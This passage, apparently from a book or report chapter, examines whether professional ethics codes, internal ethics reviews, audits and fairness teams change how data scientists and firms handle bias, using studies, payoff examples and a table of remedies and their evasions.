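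The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. Excluding students who had spent very little time on the background page did not change this result.

The professional code made little difference in the Volkswagen dilemma, a fairly clear case. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43 per cent) said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38 per cent) who had not. Almost all the professionals had said that ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation.

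However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. It would probably not have detected the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. With groups of 49 and 56, a difference has to be about 19 percentage points before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and larger when researchers run 11 tests. The biggest difference, on a question about intellectual property, was 21 points and was not statistically significant.

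The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general statement of good intentions. Participants reported what they would do, with no client or deadline, and none of the dilemmas concerned bias. Most importantly for a data scientist at an agency, nobody had to persuade a manager. A code that doesn't change her own opinion might still help her win that argument, but the experiment couldn't detect this effect.

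None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers think examples from the news may influence people more than principles do. But they didn't choose at random who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

Other research is divided. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect. A 1996 study by Susan Harrington found that codes did little to stop computer staff from misusing their employers' systems. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies as evidence that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions, but it doesn't include a new test.

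*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) found somewhat more encouraging results in five student software projects whose teams had to use a step-by-step method for ethical decisions. The study found that just having to use the method made the students take more responsibility, even when they had little enthusiasm for it. Unlike the developers in the 2018 experiment, the students had to apply the method to their own project. Five projects without a comparison group are weak evidence, but a required task plausibly works better than a document to read. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 experiment with data scientists and a question about bias.

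### "Woefully unprepared"

If codes have little effect, one reason may be that data scientists get little practice in applying them. Weaver (2026) interviewed nine data scientists about their training and work for *Beyond technical fixes*, a doctoral thesis submitted at the University of Glasgow in 2025. One said they felt "woefully unprepared" for ethical problems, and almost all had learned very little about ethics at university. One engineering graduate had attended three lectures, for no credit, which amounted to "do not do bad things". Another got some teaching on bias and carbon footprints at the very end of the degree, when they just wanted to get back to their final project.

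The engineering graduate later took graduate courses that discussed fairness only when it made "a nice math problem". Someone trained this way might be good at calculating an adverse impact ratio but not know what to do when a client ignores it.

One interviewee gave an example from South Africa that is close to the work of a retailer's data scientist, describing models that use a customer's location to influence what she buys. Apartheid governments forced many people to live in particular areas because of their race, so an address there can reveal race as well as income. A code that only forbids using race would still allow a model to use addresses that reveal it.

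Two interviewees said they had become better at handling ethical problems with experience. One said they had lacked confidence in their judgement early in their career. Training may help most at that stage, though junior staff are also the least able to stop a campaign.

Weaver listed 20 experienced data scientists from her professional network and invited them in random order until she had nine interviews. The interviewees worked in fields such as financial technology, consulting and health, and she doesn't mention advertising or retail. All nine also taught data science, so they had probably thought about gaps in the curriculum more than most. Weaver had been an executive at the organisation that ran the teaching programme she recruited from, and she acknowledges this could have influenced what they told her. Her study shows what poor training feels like to experienced data scientists,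 but not how common it is or whether better training would change their decisions.

Weaver doubts that codes and personal virtue are enough, because much of the harm comes from how organisations use power. She also cites a 2018 review by Saltz and colleagues, which compared existing codes with the research literature and found that none covered all 12 topics that a data science course should include.

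Evidence from advertising suggests that lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. Rachel Esther Lim, Sujin Kim and Skye Cooley of Oklahoma State University studied how advertising and marketing practitioners use generative AI. The Page Center reported that the practitioners struggled to apply ideas such as bias to their work. They also often postponed ethical questions and left them to the software, the client or senior managers, or treated ethics as a matter of avoiding legal trouble. Shortcuts came to seem normal because the software produced polished drafts so quickly.

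The researchers recommend teaching staff what bias looks like in real output, making time to discuss mistakes, and rewarding quality as well as speed. Their summary describes a mixed-methods study but doesn't say how many people took part, and the study is more about creative work than about choosing an audience. Still, a code addressed to individuals is unlikely to help much if each person thinks someone else is responsible for following it.

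### What a code is good for

Supporters of codes can reasonably reply that a shared standard has uses a questionnaire doesn't measure. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) describes ACM's ambition to put computing on a par with medicine and law. Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision of the code, told the site that when programmers ask themselves whether to facilitate things that are bad for society, the code states "a thousand times" that they should not.

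An employee can also cite a code when she refuses a task. Under ACM's rules, a professional's own ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment. Saying "my professional body doesn't allow this" is easier than telling a client that his campaign is unfair, and less likely to sound like a personal accusation.

Professional codes give limited legal protection to employees who refuse to break them. In 1980 New Jersey's supreme court ruled that employees can sometimes sue if they lose their jobs for such a refusal, because a code may express public policy. But the doctor who brought the case lost because the court found that the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the drug research she had refused to continue. A data scientist who relied on a duty not to "disenfranchise or oppress people" would probably have a similar problem, and one without a licence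 might find it even harder to persuade a court that the code bound her.

A more basic criticism is that codes can direct blame at the wrong people. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that shifting responsibility entirely to developers is short-sighted. A developer can't settle some questions of business ethics, such as whether a company should build a product at all. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 14 of the 22 people who answered about meeting deadlines said that this priority interfered with ethics, as did 14 of the 25 who answered about satisfying investors. Those groups are small, but a software worker can't solve either problem by reading a code. A firm might even use a code to protect itself, by telling the public that it has high standards and then blaming an analyst for failing to meet them.

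Licensing data scientists would back a code with real penalties, but it would be a clumsy remedy. A firm could avoid the requirement by renaming the job or letting a marketing manager choose the audience with the platform's own software. Licensing agency staff also wouldn't affect ad delivery, where much of the skew arises. Licensing would make more sense for a few high-stakes jobs, such as approving credit models, where the law could require a licensed person's signature.

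For most advertising work, a contract is probably a better way to make a code binding. A retailer could require its agency to report the share of men and women who were eligible for each card campaign and the share who saw it, and to pause the campaign if the gap exceeded an agreed limit. The retailer could also agree to pay for the test. Barnard's advice to hold suppliers to the same standards is consistent with this approach, though the contract would have to define "fairness" numerically before an agency could price it or a court could enforce it.

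Such a clause would also make it safer to speak up. The account director in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $20,000 a year if she complained, because she saw a 5 per cent risk of losing the client. If the contract already required the report, she would only be delivering what the client had bought. If that lowered the risk to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $4,000. But the client has to want the clause. A retailer that cares only about the cost of each new cardholder won't ask for it, and an agency that insists on it may lose the business to one that doesn't.

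## Ethics review and accountability inside the firm

A contract can require an agency to tell its client about a skewed campaign. A retailer that builds its own models has no client to require this, so someone inside the firm has to ask for the report and act on it. Many large technology companies use an ethics review for this, in which people outside the product team examine a model before it launches. Some reviewers can stop the launch, while others can only advise.

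### Reviewing a discount model

Suppose the furniture chain wants to send a $20 coupon to 40,000 of its 200,000 loyalty members. Its data scientists emailed coupons to a random sample and trained a model to predict which members would buy only if they had a coupon. The model selects 24 per cent of members under 60 (36,000 of 150,000) and 8 per cent of those 60 or older (4,000 of 50,000). Many older members never opened the trial email, so the model gives them low scores, although they might have used a paper coupon.

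*Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a company surveys a small sample of customers to decide who will get promotional discounts. It proposes that the team keep a "bias history", a record of its checks and corrections. A reviewer could use this record to see whether the team had considered who opened the emails.

A model gets an ethics review only if someone decides it needs one. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, five that sold mainly to businesses and three in social media. At the companies with established procedures, reviews were strictest for products that legal and policy staff had flagged as high-risk. Lawyers might never flag a retail chain's model for targeting sofa coupons, because it doesn't involve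 housing, employment or credit. The chain would do better to review every model that determines who gets an offer or what price they pay.

The choice of reviewers matters too. At the companies with established procedures, particular people had to approve each stage of a release, and senior leaders often read the documents closely. The approvers could include a data scientist from another team, a lawyer, someone who handles customer complaints and an executive with no coupon sales target. Many firms are less careful. *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, a review written mostly by researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, states that business executives make most decisions about AI design, with little involvement from ethics staff (Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, 2021).

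The reviewers then need evidence, and most of it comes from the team that wants to launch. Typical documents include a risk assessment, accuracy and fairness figures, and comparisons with benchmarks. Some of the senior leaders in Ahlawat and colleagues' study questioned data that looked cherry-picked. One ethics worker could not access the version of a product that customers would use, and had to write software to collect its output from outside. For the coupon model, reviewers would need the source of the training data and the offer rates by age and sex for both the model and the chain's current method.

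The reviewers can approve the model, require changes before launch, or approve it on condition that the team fixes something later. Ethics staff often negotiated conditional approvals that spread fixes over several releases. That may be sensible if the fix is slow and the harm is small, but the team has less reason to hurry once the model is earning money.

Finally, someone should be accountable when the firm ignores the review. A firm can easily leave this step out because it can hold meetings and file documents without it.

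### Advice or a veto

The coupon model is worth $50,000 a week in extra profit over a 12-week season. Retraining it with purchases from the chain's shops would take three weeks. The table gives the season's extra profit under each kind of review.

| What the product manager does | The reviewers can only advise | The reviewers can block the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launches the model unchanged | $600,000 | $0 |
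| Fixes the model first | $450,000 | $450,000 |

If the reviewers can only advise, the manager has a reason to ignore them, because she has a sales target and following their advice would cost her $150,000. If they can block the launch, she would lose $450,000 by not fixing the model, so she has a financial reason to make the fairer choice even if she doesn't care any more about older customers than before.

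Appeals can weaken the review, however. Suppose the manager can appeal to a vice-president who overrules the reviewers half the time. She earns $600,000 if she wins, and if she loses she can still fix the model and earn $450,000. Appealing earns her $525,000 on average, so she should do it every time. The firm could make appeals rarer by requiring the vice-president to sign a statement that says older members are a third as likely to get the coupon and explains why the chain accepts this, since few executives would want a lawyer or journalist to find such a statement.

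A veto also gives product teams a stronger reason to avoid the review. The manager could describe the launch as a pilot, or leave age out of the documents. If the reviewers could only advise, she could simply ignore them. And reviewers may use a veto too often, because they lose nothing when a harmless product launches late.

Starting the review early reduces both problems. Reviewers who had seen the plan for the email trial could have suggested posting some of the coupons, which would have taken almost no extra time.

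### How a review can exist on paper and change little

Ali and colleagues described decoupling as a gap between policy and practice. Decoupling can also be a gap between a practice and its intended result. The coupon team departs from policy if it skips a review that the chain requires. If the team attends every meeting and completes every form, but still only 8 per cent of older members get a coupon, the practice has not produced its intended result.

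Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix often interferes with someone's launch and a measurement rarely does. Problems can therefore be measured and left unfixed without anyone being dishonest. At one company, ethics staff built a fairness metric into the software that engineers use to compare versions of a product, but a participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

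Formal ethics procedures helped, but not always enough. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist who joined a major launch was told that there was a three-month deadline and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". In another case, the ethics team wanted a product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team thought answering them was too exciting a feature to lose, so it kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

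Many of the ethics staff did not want the final say. They saw their job as providing good information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This is reasonable if managers are held accountable for both harm and sales, but they seldom are.

Product teams did act on some arguments. The most effective was that the law required a change, and a single lawyer who said so could overrule reluctant executives. Ethics staff also succeeded by presenting a problem as a defect in the product, or by waiting for a public crisis. The study's title adapts the term "minimum viable product", the most basic version that a company is willing to release, to describe the ethics work that remains when everyone relies on these arguments. A manager who worked on fairness said that when a problem posed no legal risk and fixing it would do the product great harm, "there's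 just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

The coupon model fits that description fairly well, because the legal risk is low and the fix costs a quarter of the season's profit. The product-quality argument might still work, since older members may be good customers whom the email trial missed. But the argument is weaker for small groups, because ethics staff found it hard to justify work that affected few users. A fault that affected only blind customers might therefore remain a low priority.

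A firm can also benefit from an ethics review that changes nothing. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on research that describes how courts and regulators in employment and privacy law came to treat having a procedure as evidence of compliance. If a judge will give a firm credit for having a review committee, the firm has a reason to set one up but little reason to give it power.

One way to check for decoupling is to count the launches that reviewers changed or delayed. A count of zero is suspicious but doesn't prove that the review is useless. Teams that expected a review had to think about possible harms beforehand, and some probably fixed problems that the reviewers never saw.

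### What happens to auditors' recommendations

An audit is a more formal examination of a system against set criteria. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around algorithm auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make.

The 80 per cent figure includes any auditor who has ever had a recommendation rejected, so it doesn't show how much advice firms ignore. The auditors' answers about their powers are more informative. Of the 43 who answered, 28 (65 per cent) had no commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53 per cent) had no power to require specific changes before launch.

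None of the in-house auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, whereas 58 per cent of contracted auditors and half of independent auditors did. But in-house and contracted auditors often could not disclose their results, while independent auditors generally could. These percentages come from very small groups of 11 to 16 people each.

The auditors ranked cost and firms' reluctance to be audited at all as their two biggest obstacles. An internal audit lead at a social media company explained that people were reluctant to examine data because "if we do, we're going to find a problem", which the company would then have to fix. Lawyers in lending similarly worried about creating evidence.

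The same audit lead described a dilemma about where to put a review team. The lead considered the risk and compliance department the safest place but also the worst, because model owners don't like hearing from lawyers. A team inside the product department may get more cooperation, but it reports to a manager who has to meet a launch date.

Internal reviews sometimes stop a biased system. Costanza-Chock and colleagues mention Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Whether abandoning it helped women depends on how fairly Amazon's recruiters treated them without the algorithm.

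### When a fairness warning makes managers drop the model

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested how managers respond to different arguments about bias. They recruited about 1,000 American adults with management experience through an online survey site and divided them between two studies. Each person read two business cases, one about an algorithm for hiring engineers and one about an algorithm for small-business loans, and decided whether to recommend each algorithm. Men made up 71 per cent of the candidates the hiring algorithm recommended. The lending algorithm charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly more than white borrowers.

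In both cases, the existing human process was more unequal than the algorithm. The researchers showed this comparison to a random third of participants, let another third click to see it, and did not mention it to the rest.

In the first study, some participants also read one of two opinion articles before answering questions about their second case, while a control group read neither. One article argued that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, which the researchers call the "fatalistic" view. The other argued that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces.

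The fatalistic article lowered managers' recommendations by 0.28 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average manager to the 39th percentile. It also made them think a lawsuit or bad publicity was more likely. The other article raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations. Managers' yes-or-no answers differed clearly between the two articles, but those who read the fatalistic article did not differ significantly from those who read nothing. The evidence that the fatalistic article makes managers less enthusiastic is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them reject a model.

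The comparison with the existing process had a much larger effect than either article, raising recommendations by 0.65 standard deviations in the first study and 0.55 in the second, according to the *Online Appendix for "The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism"*. Managers also became more favourable when they imagined engineers spending six months on the fairness problem.

The second study tested whether a scientific appearance makes an argument more persuasive. Participants read an expert's report, written either by a sociologist in plain words or by a physicist with added mathematical notation. When the report was critical, the physicist's version was more damaging in the yes-or-no decision, at least before any fix. It had no clear effect when the report was favourable.

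These were imaginary cases, and only 40 to 49 per cent of participants said they made, or might make, such decisions at work. Still, the results suggest a way to present the coupon problem. Suppose the marketing staff currently choose the 40,000 recipients by hand, and pick 25 per cent of younger members and 5 per cent of older ones. The model's rates of 24 and 8 per cent are also unequal, but dropping the model would cut the number of older members who get a coupon from 4,000 to 2,500. An analyst who reports only the model's gap could cause that by accident, so she should show both sets of figures together, along with the three-week fix.

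The experiment's results complicate the advice to emphasise legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal arguments were the best way to get product teams to act, but in the experiment, fear of lawsuits was associated with abandoning the algorithm. Because human decisions are harder to audit, a firm that goes back to them may reduce its legal risk without treating anyone more fairly.

Comparing algorithms with people can also make managers complacent. Managers who read that algorithms may be fairer than people tended to see less room for improvement. A model better than a bad process may still have a bias that the firm could cheaply correct, so the analyst should ask for the fix as well as defend the model.

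### The advertising industry measures itself

In 2021, IBM's advertising business began the American advertising industry's best-known attempt to measure bias in its own systems. It studied a campaign to persuade people to get information about Covid-19 vaccines, run by the Ad Council, a non-profit that makes public-service advertising. IBM released the findings in January 2022 with the American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As), the agencies' main trade body, according to AdExchanger's *IBM Watson Advertising And The 4A's Investigate How AI Can Be Used*.

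IBM's *Changing the narrative on bias in advertising* reports on a campaign with 10 million impressions and 108 versions of the ad. An IBM product called Accelerator predicted which combination of words and images would work best for each viewer. The campaign targeted people by area and age, but the system also favoured women and people with more education. People aged 55 to 64 had favourable outcomes at 32.7 times the rate of the comparison group, a measure known as the disparate impact ratio.

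A ratio that large is hard to interpret. IBM says that less than 0.01 per cent of viewers were likely to convert. Even at 0.01 per cent, 10 million impressions would produce 1,000 conversions, or about nine for each version of the ad, before splitting them by age or education. Ratios between such small numbers can be very large by chance, and IBM doesn't give the counts behind this one. People in their late fifties may also have been more interested in the vaccine. Barwick (2022) noted at the time that IBM did not know what had caused the differences.

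The researchers then tried to correct the bias. Because conversions were so rare, they first had to discard most of the people who had not converted so that the correction method could learn from the data. They reported improvements for several disadvantaged groups. But they were adjusting predictions from a campaign that had already ended, so the test can't show whether the correction would have changed who responded to the ads.

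IBM had a commercial interest at almost every stage. It supplied the ad product, the fairness toolkit and the researchers, and it then owned the Weather Channel sites where some of the ads ran. IBM also promoted Accelerator with a case study of another Ad Council campaign. Its head of advertising products helped lead the group that wrote the Interactive Advertising Bureau's guide to bias, according to MediaPost's *Ad Industry Must Come Together To Solve Bias In Advertising, Marketing*. IBM did publish an unflattering result about its own product, but it also said the work was not meant as an audit of any brand or technology, and it invited advertisers to send it their campaign data for further research.

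In June 2022 the 4As, the agency group WPP, Delta Air Lines and others pledged to support the project. The head of the 4As said they would work to uncover bias and "talk to clients about it". She had earlier called for "real accountability", but the announcement set no limit on bias, no date for testing and no penalty for doing nothing. It is unclear how many agencies tested a campaign as a result.

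The project showed that someone with the full campaign records can look for gaps that an ordinary agency report would not show. An agency could repeat the project more convincingly by publishing the counts for each group and testing the correction on half of a live campaign.

### What became of the fairness teams

In 2022 Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed in-house teams at most of the big technology companies, including Facebook's Responsible AI team and an ethics team at Twitter. Twitter cut most of its team that November, and Meta broke up Responsible AI a year later. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 also lost their jobs before or after the study, and one said that the work of such teams "really can be wiped out overnight".

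In May 2025 NPR reported on internal plans at Meta for software to handle up to 90 per cent of the company's assessments of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said people would still assess new and complicated cases.

The clearest cases from 2026 involve AI developers and mostly concern safety rather than fairness. Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its lobbying and public policy department, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff worried that this would reduce the team's independence. OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). Its head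 of ethics had left after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026).

Some fairness work continues. LinkedIn's responsible AI team was still running the encrypted bias tests described earlier when its engineers wrote about them in 2026. Nobody seems to have counted the remaining teams, and there is almost no public information about agencies or retailers, many of which may never have had one. The known cases suggest that a review is fragile if it depends on one team's budget and one executive's support.

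### Six remedies and how to evade them

| Remedy | Incentive it changes | How a firm can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Named executive owner | A senior person's reputation depends on the result | Appoint someone who doesn't control launches |
| Protected budget | Fairness staff depend less on favours from product teams | Keep the budget but fill the team's time with other compliance work |
| Launch veto | An unfixed problem costs the product team its launch date | Classify the model as low-risk, or call the launch a pilot |
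| Outside audit | The auditor has a reputation to protect and no sales target | Choose a lenient auditor, or limit what it may examine |
| Published results | Customers, journalists and regulators can react | Publish averages that hide the gap, or stop testing |
| Contract terms between client and agency | The agency gets paid for checking | Define the acceptable gap loosely, or never ask for the report |

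A named executive and a veto work better together. An executive without a veto can be blamed for launches she could not stop, and if no executive is named, nobody in particular has to explain why the firm overruled its reviewers. A protected budget matters most in a bad year, when managers look to cut work that brings in no revenue, but even with one, a product team can still reject the findings.

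Outside audits are easy to weaken because the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe disputes over audits at two companies that sell hiring software. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting an audit and making readers accept a confidentiality agreement before seeing it. Researchers objected when pymetrics promoted a "third-party audit" that it had funded and its own employees had helped write. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can even excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make firms accountable for their algorithms. Meta's housing ads are a partial exception, though in that case a court could enforce the targets.

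Publishing test results exposes a firm to public pressure, and 89 per cent of respondents to the auditor survey agreed that companies don't act on AI ethics without it. But if a firm must publish every test it runs and can choose whether to test, its safest choice is to run none. A publication rule must therefore also require testing, and a firm is unlikely to impose that requirement on itself for long if its rivals don't.

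For the furniture chain, the cheapest useful combination is probably a veto over models that set offers or prices and a named executive who must sign any decision to overrule that veto. A contract that pays for testing would do more at a small agency, which can't support a review committee and whose client can overrule its decisions anyway. No study seems to have compared these remedies in firms that sell or advertise, so this ranking is based on the incentives and on evidence from technology companies.
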